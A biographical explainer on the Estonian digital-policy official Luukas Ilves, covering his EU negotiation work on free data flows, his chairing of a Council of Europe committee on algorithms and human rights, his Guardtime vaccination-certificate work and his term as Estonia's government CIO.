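# Luukas Ilves: from Estonian digital diplomat to government chief information officer

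## How did Luukas Ilves become a digital diplomat for Estonia?

Luukas Kristjan Ilves is an Estonian digital-policy official. He has worked for the Estonian government in Tallinn and Brussels, ran the state's digital affairs from 2022 to 2024, and has since advised Ukraine's government on AI. He is also the lead author of "The Agentic State", a proposal for running public administration with AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. His father, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, was president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016.

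| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| from about 2008 | Policy planner, Estonian Ministry of Defence |
| by 2012 | Head of international relations, Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) |
| probably between 2012 and 2014 | National expert in the cabinet of Neelie Kroes, vice-president of the European Commission |
| 2014 to early 2018 | Counsellor for digital affairs, Estonia's Permanent Representation to the EU |
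| 2018 to 2021 | The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, then the cybersecurity company Guardtime |
| January 2022 to February 2024 | Government chief information officer |
| afterwards | Adviser to Ukraine's deputy prime minister |

Ilves became chief information officer at the beginning of 2022 and announced his resignation on 19 February 2024, according to ERR News' *Minister wants educational requirements lowered in search for digital undersecretary*.

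Most biographies of Ilves are speaker notes for conferences and list his first jobs without years, so the dates have to be pieced together. According to Human Rights Estonia's *Luukas Ilves*, a note for a 2018 conference, he had by then spent almost ten years as an official at the Ministry of Defence, RIA and the Commission, and the last four as counsellor in Brussels. That puts his start at about 2008. He cannot have joined RIA before 2011, when it was created, and he gave a RIA address for his article in the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Estonian Information Society Yearbook 2011/2012*, whose chronology runs to July 2012. Judging by the order of jobs in the conference note, his Commission posting probably fell between 2012 and 2014, though he could have gone to the Commission before RIA.

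### The digital state he came to represent

Estonia has a thinly spread population of about 1.3 million. Toomas Vaks of RIA argued in the same yearbook that without information technology, many services there would be impossible or very expensive to provide because there would be too few people to staff them.

The system depends on an identity card, which residents use to log in to public and private services and to sign documents. A digital signature has the same legal force as one on paper. Estonia issued the first cards in January 2002. Ten years later, 1.2 million people held a valid card and cardholders had made 72.6 million digital signatures, although only about half of cardholders had ever used the card electronically.

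The card works with X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), a data exchange system that dates from 2001. Public bodies keep their own databases, and there is no central one. When a doctor opens a patient's record, the card proves who the doctor is, X-Road sends the request to the database that holds the record and returns the answer, and the system logs the access so that snooping can be detected. Toomas Hendrik Ilves described the design this way in the IMF's *Estonia's Remarkable Digital Transformation* (2018). The Baltic Course reported that about 1,000 Estonian institutions were exchanging data through X-Road by around 2017.

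RIA maintains and defends these systems. The government formed the agency from the Estonian Informatics Centre, gave it the power to supervise the security of vital services, and made the national team for handling computer attacks part of it. Only 19 people there worked on cyber security.

All of this largely stopped at the border, which is one reason Estonia wanted the rest of the EU to adopt similar rules. Jaan Priisalu, then director general of the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), said in its *Finland to create a data exchange layer* (2013) that digital signatures and electronic tax operations valid across borders would save everyone time and money. Finns make about eight million visits to Estonia a year, and a Finn who runs out of medicine in Tallinn needs a pharmacy that can read a Finnish prescription. There was also a commercial motive, as Estonian technology firms had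 set up a joint demonstration centre to raise the country's profile as an "e-state" and speed up their exports.

The remaining reason is Estonia's size. Votes among EU governments depend largely on population, so a country as small as Estonia has to persuade others. Kraiko's (2019) master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Small State Strategies to Influence the EU's Decision-Making Process*, describes the usual remedy as "niche diplomacy", in which a small state picks a few subjects, learns them better than anyone else and offers itself as the model. Sweden did this with the environment and Luxembourg with finance. Estonia, which was known in Brussels for saying little in everyday negotiations, chose digital government.

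### Defence, RIA and the Commission

Ilves studied international relations at Stanford University and came to digital policy through security work. In 2007, cyber attacks hit Estonian government and private websites, and the government adopted its first cyber security strategy the next year. The Ministry of Defence coordinated that work until 2011, when the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, RIA's parent ministry, took over. Ilves moved from the defence ministry to RIA at about the same time. It is unclear whether he moved because of the reorganisation, or what exactly he worked on as a policy planner.

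His yearbook article, "Estonia: Building a safer global cyberspace", is an early example of his thinking, though an official writing in a government yearbook gives the government's line. He compared cyberspace to the seas of the 18th century: attackers crossed borders with impunity, state agents were hard to tell from freelancers, and attacking cost less than defending. He argued that states should agree on norms of behaviour online, some of them taken from the law of armed conflict. They should also pursue ordinary cybercrime hard, because it gives cover to government-sponsored espionage and attacks, and leave companies and civil society a say in running the internet, so that security does not crowd out freedom. Estonia was then one of 15 countries contributing to a UN expert group on such norms. Ilves warned that as the talks grew more technical, keeping the lead would "challenge a small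 country with an even smaller public sector", a difficulty he faced in his own work over the next several years.

The other part of the RIA job was exporting X-Road. According to a CYBERSEC Forum speaker note (2018), Ilves led Estonia's push to integrate its e-government systems with those of neighbouring countries and the EU. Finland was the main success. The Baltic Course reported that the Finnish government decided in 2013 to build its own data exchange layer and work with Estonia on it, and that the two countries then agreed to start from the existing Estonian source code, with the first cross-border pilots due in 2014. They later set up a joint institute to develop X-Road and shared its costs. Ilves's part in this is hard to judge, because the claim that he led the push comes from a speaker biography, which speakers usually supply themselves. RIA's own announcement quotes Priisalu, and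 the two prime ministers discussed the subject when they met.

Even less detail is available about his time with Kroes. A national expert is an official whom a member state lends to an EU institution. According to Kraiko, the Commission gains knowledge it lacks, and the member state learns early what the Commission is planning. Kroes's cabinet was a good place for Estonia to have someone because only the Commission can propose EU laws, and Kroes was enthusiastic about digital policy. She had called open public data "new gold" for Europe.

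### One negotiation, step by step

In 2014 Ilves moved to the Permanent Representation, the diplomatic mission through which Estonia negotiates EU law. He led the team for cyber security, e-government, telecommunications, data, privacy and postal regulation. Counsellors do the groundwork for the Council, where national governments legislate. They go through bills article by article in working parties with officials from every member state, and report home on what each country wants. A counsellor usually argues for one country, but when that country holds the six-month Council presidency, its officials chair the meetings and have to find a text that enough of the others can accept.

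Estonia first held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2017, six months earlier than planned, because Britain had voted to leave the EU and gave up its slot. Estonia's top priority was a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, which is data that does not concern an identifiable person, such as machine readings or company accounts. Some countries required firms to store certain data of this kind within their borders, and Estonia wanted to abolish most of these "localisation" rules. Kraiko reconstructed the negotiation from documents and interviews with eight Estonian civil servants.

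The mission's staff started work before there was any text to discuss. They tracked every digital item in the Commission's work programme, forecast which ones would reach the Council during Estonia's presidency, and revised the forecast halfway through the preceding Maltese presidency. Estonia had also sent some officials to Brussels a couple of years early, so that they would know their counterparts before they needed favours from them.

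The next task was to get the Commission to act. It had promised a proposal on data flows for 2016 but had not produced one. That May, Estonia had joined a letter in which 14 heads of state and government asked for one. Three months earlier, President Ilves had told the European Parliament that data should become the EU's "fifth freedom", alongside goods, services, capital and people, an idea that Estonian officials had already been discussing, according to Estonian World's *Estonia and the road to the free movement of data in Europe* (2017). The slogan drew attention, but it also made a few governments fear that Estonia meant to reopen the EU's founding treaty. Many also thought that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already covered everything to do with data.

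So the Estonians changed their pitch. In June 2017 they published a vision paper that explained how non-personal data differed from the data the privacy law covered and which problems a new law should solve. They also commissioned a study from the Lisbon Council, where Ilves went to work half a year later. In mid-July they gathered ministers in Tallinn, who agreed that the obstacles should be removed, though Agence Europe's *Member states acknowledge importance of ending unjustified data localisation obligations* already reported that disputes were likely over who owns data and who is liable for it. The Commission published its proposal on 13 September.

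Kraiko credits the Estonian campaign with bringing about the proposal, which is plausible but probably too generous. The Commission had committed to a proposal two years earlier, and the commissioner in charge, Andrus Ansip, was a former Estonian prime minister who wanted it well advanced before his term ended in 2019. Most of the people who told Kraiko that the campaign worked had run it. Some of them also described the Tallinn Digital Summit of EU leaders as a push for the proposal, but the summit took place on 29 September, two weeks after the proposal was published.

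From then on, the mission's control of the calendar mattered most. The working party on telecommunications met nine times on the file between 25 September and 18 December, including four times in the last eleven days. The chair would open discussion of a new article before the previous one had closed, so that drafting of the earlier one could continue in the background and the next meeting only had to confirm it. When talks stalled, the presidency proposed a new compromise text, as it did on 8 December. Staff from the Council's secretariat and the Commission helped with the wording.

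France and Germany were hard to persuade, and their votes weigh heavily. Both had localisation rules of their own, for example in telecommunications. Estonian officials met their French and German counterparts at every level up to prime minister, formally and informally, to find out what they objected to and why, reasoning that an objection is easier to accommodate when the reason for it is known. This reasonable approach does not seem to have decided the outcome. France came round because its new president, Emmanuel Macron, favoured digital legislation, and Germany, which was divided internally, followed France. Kraiko concludes that the situation changed regardless of what Estonia did.

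When the working party has taken a file as far as it can, the file goes to the member states' ambassadors and, if necessary, to ministers. The ambassadors discussed this one on 17 November. On 4 December the telecommunications ministers backed the plan to settle a common position before the end of the year, according to EU Reporter's *#Estonia wants data to move freely in Europe* (2017). The ambassadors approved that position on 20 December, eleven days before Estonia's presidency ended. Under the agreed text, as EUbusiness summarised it, a government could require firms to keep data in the country only for reasons of public security, and had to notify the Commission of any such rule.

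### Results and credit

The Council's position of 20 December was a mandate to negotiate with the European Parliament. Bulgaria took over that task when it assumed the chair in January 2018. An EU law took 22 months on average from proposal to signature, and the Estonians had known that they would not get as far as talks with the Parliament. They had moved quickly, bringing a contested file from proposal to common position in just over three months. The regulation became law in November 2018.

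The presidency also produced the Tallinn Declaration on eGovernment, a political commitment without legal force, which 32 ministers signed on 6 October. They promised to offer services digitally by default and to ask citizens for the same information only once. The September summit put data and AI on the agenda for heads of government, but it ended with 17 points drawn up by the Estonian prime minister rather than formal Council conclusions. On 25 October the EU signed a law electronically for the first time. The new European telecommunications code, a much larger bill than the one on data, was still under discussion when ministers held their last meeting under Estonian chairmanship.

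It is unclear how much of this was Ilves's own work. The data file fell within his team's field, and eGov Conference's *Luukas Ilves* (2025) credits him with leading the Council's legislative work on telecommunications, data and cyber security. ERR News' *Luukas Kristjan Ilves to run for Reform Party at European elections* credits him only with leading the digital policy team and programme at the Permanent Representation. That wording nearly matches an earlier speaker note, e-Estonia's *Digital* (2022), so it may not be independent confirmation. Kaja Kallas, who dealt with him when she was a member of the European Parliament, later vouched for his knowledge of technology and of Brussels, though as a party leader presenting her candidate.

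Kraiko's thesis does not mention Ilves. Her interviewees include another counsellor for digital affairs at the mission, Jaana Sahk, who had held that post since 2016, and Kaspar Kala, an adviser at the economics ministry in Tallinn, whose staff handled the substance of the regulation. The Government Office set the priorities, and the mission coordinated strategy and advised the experts. Ilves probably managed the Brussels side of a national effort and was responsible for several files at once. It is not clear who chaired the nine meetings on data or drafted the compromises.

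In February 2018 President Kersti Kaljulaid decorated 14 people as organisers of Estonia's EU Council presidency, and Ilves and six of the others received the Order of the White Star, fourth class, according to ERR News' *President of Estonia to bestow state decorations on 166 individuals* (2018). By then Ilves had left government for the Lisbon Council.

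## What did he do outside government between 2018 and 2021?

Ilves held two jobs in the four years between his Brussels posting and his appointment as chief information officer. By March 2018 he was deputy director and senior fellow at the Lisbon Council, the think tank Estonia had commissioned for its study of data flows. He still held that post in September 2019. He then became head of strategy at Guardtime, an Estonian company that sells ways to prove that nobody has altered a piece of data. While at the Lisbon Council he also chaired a committee on human rights and AI, and that work is the best documented part of these years.

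### A second phase for the digital single market

The fullest statement of his views from his time at the Lisbon Council is the short abstract of a talk called "DSM 2.0", which he gave at ITAPA, a Slovak conference on digital government. DSM stands for digital single market, the EU's effort to let online services and data cross its internal borders as easily as goods do. The abstract is undated, but Ilves wrote about the European agenda for "the next five years", which suggests he had in mind the Commission due to take office in 2019.

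He argued that these years would decide whether Europe could keep up with the United States and China while avoiding the dangers of digital disruption, and that the public sector would be central to the outcome. Much of the first phase of the single market had consisted of removing barriers, such as the localisation rules that Estonia campaigned against in 2017. Ilves now wanted governments to build as well, by improving their online services at every level, providing secure identities and system architectures, opening up data and organising its sharing, and bringing about collaboration in fields such as transport, health and energy.

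This is largely the Estonian model extended to Europe, with the identity card and X-Road as prototypes. There is a good case for it, since no single company can give everyone an identity that all public bodies accept. But the EU has many governments with their own systems, so it can't settle on one card as easily as Estonia's single government can. Companies also rarely share valuable data just because a government invites them to. Someone has to pay or compel them, and Ilves did not say in the talk's abstract which he preferred. The Commission later moved in a similar direction, with plans for shared data spaces in 2020 and an EU-wide digital identity in 2021, though there is no sign that his talk influenced either.

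Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, lists him as a contributor to the Vision Europe Dialogue 2019, on the question "How could we make Europe a pioneer of the fair data economy?"

### Human rights and algorithms

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, that had 47 member states in 2018. That year it convened MSI-AUT, a committee of 13 experts, eight of them academics, on how automated data processing and AI affect human rights. The members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Joe McNamee, who ran the campaign group European Digital Rights at the time.

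Ilves was both a member of this committee and its chair, although some biographies call him one and some the other. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018), the members unanimously elected him chair, as the only candidate, at their first meeting on 6 and 7 March 2018. He still chaired the committee at its fourth and last meeting, in September 2019.

The Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing* lists four texts that the committee produced. One was a declaration on the power of algorithms to manipulate people, which the member governments adopted in February 2019. In it, the experts wanted governments, among other things, to reconsider whether their rules for fair elections still worked in the digital age. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, wrote a study of who is responsible when an AI system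 does harm, which is a difficult question when many people were involved. Another study dealt with defamation law. The main text was a recommendation to governments on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems.

Other people drafted the recommendation. The committee first gave the job to Pierluigi Perri, a professor of computer law in Milan. When he unexpectedly became unavailable, an outside consultant, Julia Powles, wrote the first version, which the members discussed in September 2018, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018). Perri and McNamee had revised it by March 2019. A public consultation then brought in more than 50 sets of comments, some of which conflicted. That September, the committee went through the text line by line and agreed on it by consensus, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019). Members had until the end of that week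 to object in writing, and none did.

Ilves's own contribution to the wording can't be identified, because the minutes do not attribute any phrase or compromise to him. A chair can do a lot to bring a group to consensus, and this was a difficult group, with campaigners and government officials on the committee and people from Google and Microsoft at its meetings.

#### The definition

At their first meeting the experts decided not to define artificial intelligence, and they wrote about "algorithmic systems" instead. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) defines these as applications, often based on mathematical optimisation, that perform one or more tasks such as gathering, combining, cleaning, sorting and classifying data, drawing inferences from it, selecting, prioritising, recommending and deciding.

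This definition covers both an email spam filter and a program that predicts crime for the police. The breadth is useful because someone who wrongly loses a benefit is just as badly off whether the program followed fixed rules or learned from data. An agency cannot escape the guidelines by arguing that its software is not AI. But the definition also covers much ordinary software, so the experts needed a further test to decide which uses should face the strictest demands. They called a use "high risk" if it could have serious consequences for individuals, or if people had no alternative to the system and a violation of their rights was therefore particularly likely.

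#### What it asks of governments and companies

Suppose a city wants to buy software that ranks benefit claimants by how likely they are to be committing fraud. Under the recommendation, it should assess the effects on human rights before it buys. Because the use is high risk, independent experts should review the assessment, and the city should make it public. The supplier cannot use trade secrets to prevent this. The city should look for bias in the data and compare the software's performance with that of other methods. If the assessment reveals a serious risk that nobody can reduce, the city should not use the software, and if it is already running, the city should switch it off at least until it has dealt with the risk.

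The city should tell claimants at first contact that an algorithm plays a part in the decision. Claimants who disagree with the result should have the right to an explanation, a hearing and a thorough review, with the possibility of a decision made without automation. They cannot waive this right.

Other demands concern the state as a whole. Governments should equip regulators to supervise these systems, keep basic services available by non-digital means, and hold public debates about which public service decisions algorithms should never make. They should also allow people, within legal limits, to deliberately make themselves unreadable to machines. These demands were hard to meet for any government that wanted to automate its services, as Estonia did.

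The section on opaque systems is the hardest to apply. In 2018 the members had wanted the text to be "innovation-neutral", meaning neither for nor against new technology. The final version leans towards caution, and the Council of Europe's official announcement, *Algorithms and automation*, led with a call for a "precautionary approach". Under the recommendation, states should refuse systems that carry a high risk of irreversible damage, or that are so opaque that human control becomes impractical. Yet the recommendation acknowledges that even designers often do not know what information a system relies on for its decisions. It leaves governments to decide how much opacity is too much. A strict reading could keep many machine-learning systems out of government, while a loose one would exclude almost none, because an agency can usually claim that a member of staff is supervising.

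Companies of every size should check whether their systems harm human rights, though small firms may do this more simply. They should make consent to data use as easy to withdraw as to give, ensure customers can reach human reviewers, and publish the number and type of complaints they receive. They should also give independent researchers access to relevant data, within the limits of privacy law.

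#### Legal force and reception

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the recommendation on 8 April 2020. It is not binding, although the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to those governments. The law firm Covington pointed out that EU laws often build on Council of Europe standards, so a text of this kind can have an effect later. It also thought the draft broadly echoed the EU's April 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. A different Council of Europe committee later wrote a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which the ministers adopted in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

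Civil society groups mostly liked the experts' draft. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed it "with great enthusiasm" in *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019). Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation had asked for changes that August, including an explicit mention of freedom of assembly, which the adopted text contains. They had also wanted mandatory human rights assessments for all algorithmic systems that public authorities use, but the adopted text calls for them only where the risk is high.

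ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, was pleased that the adopted text included some of its suggestions, but wanted a stronger duty to consult civil society and human rights organisations, both when governments write laws and when they assess individual systems. Its worry was reasonable, because the clause on legislation refers only to "all relevant stakeholders" and affected parties, and a government could meet much of that requirement by talking to industry. The generally warm reception means less than it seems to, because several of the groups had helped to shape the text. ECNL's legal adviser attended two of the four meetings, and the Council of Europe's data protection committee, which also welcomed the draft, had sent an expert to all of them.

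### Guardtime and the vaccination certificate

Guardtime's technology, KSI Blockchain, can show that a record is unchanged without revealing what is in it. A program turns each record into a short code, or hash. The same record always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different one, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct a record from its hash. The system then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one top hash represents the whole batch. With four records a, b, c and d, and h as the hash function, the top hash is h(h(h(a), h(b)), h(h(c), h(d))). Guardtime publishes such hashes widely, so that nobody, including the company, can quietly replace one. The owner of record a can later check it using only the record, the hash of b and the combined hash of c and d. If these produce the published hash, the record has not changed. For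 a batch of a million records, the check takes about 20 steps.

The method cannot show that a record was true when it was entered. If a nurse registers a vaccination that never happened, the system will prove that nobody has altered the false entry.

Ilves led Guardtime's work with governments, international organisations and NGOs, according to *Luukas Kristjan Ilves*, a speaker biography from the e-Governance Conference. It lists his subjects as digital sovereignty (a state's control over its own data and systems), the move to cloud computing, trustworthy AI and the response to COVID-19. The COVID-19 work is the best documented publicly.

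On 6 October 2020, Estonia's prime minister, Jüri Ratas, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, signed a memorandum by video. Estonia offered its experience and technology to the WHO and its member states. The first project was to be a digital vaccination certificate, led by Guardtime's VaccineGuard platform, according to Guardtime slides that the Dutch health ministry later released. Joller (2021) observed in *Gaining Trust Advantage for the Vaccination Certificate Platform* that the paper certificates then in use had changed little since the WHO introduced them in 1969.

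Guardtime planned to combine its blockchain with X-Road. The platform would also help governments manage priority groups and track how many people had been vaccinated. Ain Aaviksoo, the company's chief medical officer, told Medical Xpress (2021) that health data would stay where it was and the system would supply "cryptographic proof of the certificate and its issuance process". A border guard could then check a foreign certificate without seeing the traveller's medical file. The proof was also supposed to show that the vaccine itself was authentic, and AstraZeneca's Estonian branch joined the tests for this purpose. Guardtime announced that Estonia, Hungary and Iceland were the first countries to sign up for the pilot.

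In March 2021, Kalle Killar, an undersecretary at Estonia's social affairs ministry, said that the country's digital vaccine certificates would be ready in April but that a global certificate would probably take years, according to Medical Xpress' *Estonia to issue digital vaccine certificates from April* (2021). Estonian World's *Estonia introduces a digital vaccine passport* reported that Estonians could soon get their certificates from the national patient portal.

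The EU introduced its own certificate in July 2021, using conventional digital signatures instead of a blockchain, and in 2023 the WHO based its global network on the EU system. This was a sensible choice because an ordinary signature already shows who issued a certificate and that nobody has changed it. Guardtime's method adds stronger evidence of when a record was made, but travellers mainly needed a certificate that every country could read.

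It is unclear how much of this Ilves did himself. Aaviksoo spoke to the press about the platform, and Ratas signed the agreement with the WHO. Ilves was in charge of the company's work with governments and international organisations, so he probably helped arrange the pilots, but his biography says only that he worked on the COVID-19 response.

By 2023 he had also founded the Tech Green Pledge, which the same biography describes as a network of technology companies committed to fighting climate change. The biography does not mention how many joined or whether they cut their emissions.

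## What did he do as Estonia's government chief information officer?

Ilves left Guardtime at the start of 2022 for the most senior digital job in the Estonian civil service. He became deputy secretary general for digital development at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, one level below the ministry's top official. In English, the holder of this position is usually called the government chief information officer (CIO). The job covered the digital state (public bodies' online services and data systems), national cyber security, and communications, including telecoms networks and postal services.

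Taavi Kotka and then Siim Sikkut held the post before Ilves. Kotka, a former software executive, is best known for e-Residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Sikkut served under seven ministers in five years. Ilves served under three in just over two years: Andres Sutt, Kristjan Järvan and Tiit Riisalo.

The Government Office chose Sikkut's successor through an open competition, with applications due by 20 October 2021. The job notice, Riigikantselei's *Digiarengu asekantsler* (2021), offered a five-year term. Applicants needed a master's degree or equivalent and at least three years' experience leading digital strategy or running an organisation. They also had to write a two-page essay on the five most important tasks in developing Estonia's digital society. The office preferred people who had worked in both government and business, which matched Ilves's background.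 The Lisbon Council (2021), his former employer, reported his appointment on 16 December.

The new CIO was supposed to improve public digital services, speed up innovation, merge the state's basic IT services, extend good internet connections to the whole country and modernise the postal service. He had little power to make other agencies cooperate. "Everyone owns their own service," Sikkut said in his exit interview, ERR News' *Sikkut*. The ministry could offer tools, help and encouragement, but each agency built its own systems. During the pandemic, for example, people returning from abroad had to log in with their identity card and then type in an address and phone number the state already had. Estonia had a rule against asking for the same information twice, but nobody could enforce it. Sikkut wanted the ministry to have that power, but some other ministries objected. The quality of Estonian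 services in these years is therefore a poor measure of the CIO's work.

### Cyber defence after the invasion

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two months after Ilves took over. In Estonia, the most visible effect online was a rise in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which attackers send a website so much traffic that it can't respond to ordinary visitors. These attacks are easy to organise and don't give the attackers access to data.

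The largest wave of cyberattacks in 2022 came in August. On 16 August the government removed a Soviet T-34 tank monument outside Narva, on the Russian border, and six other monuments in the area. The attacks peaked that day and the next, and the pro-Russian group Killnet claimed to have hit 207 websites.

On 18 August, Ilves wrote on Twitter that Estonia had faced its most extensive cyber attacks since 2007, but that they had been ineffective, ERR News reported in *Estonia subjected to 'extensive' cyberattacks after moving Soviet monuments* (2022). He said that services had kept running and that websites had stayed up with "some brief and minor exceptions". He praised the teams at RIA and elsewhere and added, "As Gov't CIO, I slept well." Euronews (2022) also reported his comments, including his remark that the attacks had gone "largely unnoticed in Estonia".

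RIA's figures mostly support him. The agency counted 12 attacks on state institutions and four on private organisations. Nine of the 16 had no detectable impact, and the other seven may have interrupted services for several minutes.

Still, Ilves made the day sound slightly better than it was. Tõnu Tammer, who headed RIA's incident response team, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Estonia's Battle Against a Deluge of DDoS Attacks* (2022) that the tax and customs board's website was down from 12.30 to 13.40 on 17 August, although the tax services kept working. SK ID Solutions, which authenticates people who log in with the identity card, also had short interruptions, according to its head, Kalev Pihl. A longer failure there would have been much more serious than losing any one website, because so many services depend on the card.

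The comparison with 2007 is about the scale of the attacks, not the damage. The earlier attacks lasted 22 days and affected 58 websites, when Estonia was much less prepared. Ilves also had good reason to sound relaxed, since groups like Killnet want publicity. Tammer refused to name the attackers because it would give them undeserved attention.

Most of the credit for the defence belongs to RIA's technical staff. Tammer also credited the government for paying for the tools they used. Some of that money predates Ilves's time in the job. The 2022 state budget included an extra €30 million for digital systems, part of it for central cyber security.

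RIA registered 484 DDoS attacks in 2023, 60% more than in 2022, and judged that 139 of them had an impact, according to its *Cyber Security in Estonia 2024* (2024). The attackers had also become more methodical, often testing a target with a short attack and, if it went down, returning with a much longer one. In September they hit Ridango, the company that runs ticket sales for the state-owned railway, and passengers could not buy tickets online or pay by card on trains for nearly a day.

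In November, attackers who claimed to be Iranian disabled the controls of eight boiler units at an Estonian district heating company. They were targeting a type of Israeli-made controller wherever it was used. The company switched the boilers to manual operation and kept the heat on, but had to replace the damaged equipment.

RIA recorded 3,314 cyber incidents with an impact in 2023, up from 2,237 in 2021 but still below the 2018 figure. More than half of the 2023 incidents were phishing. Meanwhile, the agency had expanded its cyber security service from about 30 people to more than 100 over a few years, starting before Ilves arrived.

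### A government app from Ukrainian code

Estonia built its digital state around a plastic card and a computer, while Ukraine, which started later, designed its services for phones. Ukraine's Diia app, launched in 2020, lets people use digital documents in place of physical ones. Estonian World's *Estonia and Ukraine to strengthen cooperation in developing digital society* describes a cooperation agreement under which RIA and the Ukrainian agency Diia were to pilot a national app for Estonia.

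The Estonian company Cybernetica had developed Ukraine's data exchange system, Trembita, which closely resembles X-Road, and Ukraine had also drawn on Estonian experience for its digital identity. In a statement published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ilves said that Estonia in turn had much to learn from Ukraine's user-friendly mobile services and from how quickly Ukrainians had created new ones during the war, sometimes within days.

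In January 2023 he and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, presented the Estonian app, mRiik, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Diia team had shared its code and design approach. Testers could use the app from February, and the full launch was planned for mid-2023, according to the European Commission (2023).

mRiik did not launch on schedule. It was still in its second phase of development when Ilves left office in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia outlines procurement plans for digital ID app*. The main obstacle was legal. The pilot version displayed copies of identity documents, which do not prove identity under Estonian law, so the government had to amend the Identity Documents Act before data on a phone could serve as proof. RIA was also still working on the app's functions and design. Reusing Diia's code had saved some programming, but Estonia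 still needed a law like the one that made Diia useful, so that officials could not refuse digital documents.

This is the project from these years most visibly associated with Ilves. It began while he was in office, and he presented it to an international audience, but he left before it was finished. The mid-2023 date was probably never realistic, since the legal work was still going on months later.

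Much of his department's work was less visible. Kristi Hunt, who headed digital state development under him, said that sustainable IT management had a significantly greater impact than individual outstanding projects, according to The Baltic Times' *Kristi Hunt to head up digital state development*. In the March 2023 general election, Estonians cast more votes online than on paper for the first time. This was a milestone for the digital state, but online voting had been available since 2005 and no single CIO can take much credit for it.

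### Bürokratt and the white paper

Ilves also inherited the government's best-known AI project. Bürokratt, conceived in 2020, was to be a shared virtual assistant for public bodies. People would tell it in ordinary Estonian what they needed, and it would arrange that without their having to know which agency was responsible. Work on Bürokratt was already under way when Sikkut handed over the job, and he expected EU funds to pay for further development.

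It is hard to establish how far Bürokratt advanced between 2022 and early 2024. Answering questions is easier for an assistant than registering a birth or renewing a permit, which requires it to act in an agency's own system. Some of those systems were in bad shape, which a better chatbot could not fix. Sikkut said the population register needed to be completely rebuilt and the system for foreigners' permits was "horribly out of date". In 2018 parliament had amended the law on foreigners so often that police officers had to do some of the work with pen and paper. Expectations also rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Bürokratt was already two years old.

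The other main AI item is the Data and AI White Paper 2024–2030, from January 2024. In a letter to other public bodies, Ilves wrote that the ministry was drafting white papers on AI and data, cyber security, electronic identity and the "personal state", and would build the papers' aims into Estonia's digital development plan for 2030. He asked the recipients what the plan lacked in their fields. He was therefore in charge of the wider planning exercise, though it is unclear how much of the AI paper was his own work. He announced his resignation about a month after it appeared, so carrying it out was left to others.

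AI became a much larger part of the job in these years. The Government Office did not mention it when it advertised the post in 2021. Its advertisement for a successor post, Riigikantselei's *Justiits- ja Digiministeeriumi digiriigi asekantsler*, had a January 2025 deadline and listed making Estonia a world leader in using AI and data as one of the main tasks.

### The cost of keeping systems running

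Sikkut left Ilves a funding gap. The state was spending about €190 million a year on IT, plus around €30 million from the EU, mostly for investment. The extra €30 million for 2022 was a one-off. Sikkut calculated that just maintaining what already existed would take about €70 million more than planned in the 2023 budget. This meant making the extra €30 million permanent and adding roughly €40 million. When his interviewer described the digital state as running on "spit, duct tape and headwind", Sikkut replied that even its improvised services were almost the best in the world, but that making them the best would take investment.

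He had earlier put the shortfall at about €100 million, including the cost of rebuilding old systems, according to ERR News' *Paper*. Sutt, the minister when Ilves arrived, had told agencies not to develop anything new until they had found the money to maintain it, according to ERR News' *Estonia directs additional €14.4 million to digital state upgrades in 2022*. The instruction was sensible, but it made ambitious projects harder to start.

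Ilves does not appear to have published his own estimate, but the National Audit Office of Estonia found that state IT expenditure and investment almost doubled between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes his two years in the role. The table uses the figures in ERR News' *Estonia's public IT spending and investments doubled in 6 years, finds audit*.

| State IT | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | €45 million | €83 million |
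| Hardware, software rental, hosting and maintenance | €38 million | €77 million |
| Staff costs | €40 million | €97 million |
| Staff in IT units | 1,064 | 1,743 |

Consumer prices in Estonia rose by roughly 40% over the same years, so the real increase was considerably smaller. The growth also began before Ilves took office, and it is unclear how much of it he secured. Ministries still reported having less than they needed, although they assess their own needs and have little reason to understate them.

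The auditors' other finding was that nobody had compiled an overview of the state's IT spending or systematically analysed the figures in its accounting and payroll systems. The audit office directed this criticism at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which took over the field in 2024, but the overview was also missing under Sikkut and Ilves. This finding is more awkward for the CIO's office, because compiling an overview would probably not have required the powers over other agencies that Sikkut said he lacked.

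### Leaks and faulty records

Before Ilves took office, the National Audit Office warned that Estonia had a good reputation as a digital state but was on course to become an average one. Several failures in 2023 made the state's digital weaknesses easier to see.

In March it emerged that the Social Insurance Board had mistakenly published 103 internal orders on a public website over a ten-month period. Some contained details about children and about parents who had not paid support. In December the public learned that someone had stolen the personal and health data of about 10,000 people from Asper Biogene, a genetic testing company, and was threatening to publish it unless paid a ransom.

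The case that best shows how the digital state works came in September. A bug in Perearst3, a program that several dozen family medicine centres used to send data to the national health system, had put information about the wrong person into about 600 medical histories. Secure data exchange can't prevent this kind of error, because the sender is authorised and the message arrives intact. The faulty code dated from 2018. Medisoft, the company that made the program, had received a warning in March 2023 but treated the problem as a one-off. The Health Board had to tell ambulance crews and emergency rooms to be wary of data from centres using the program.

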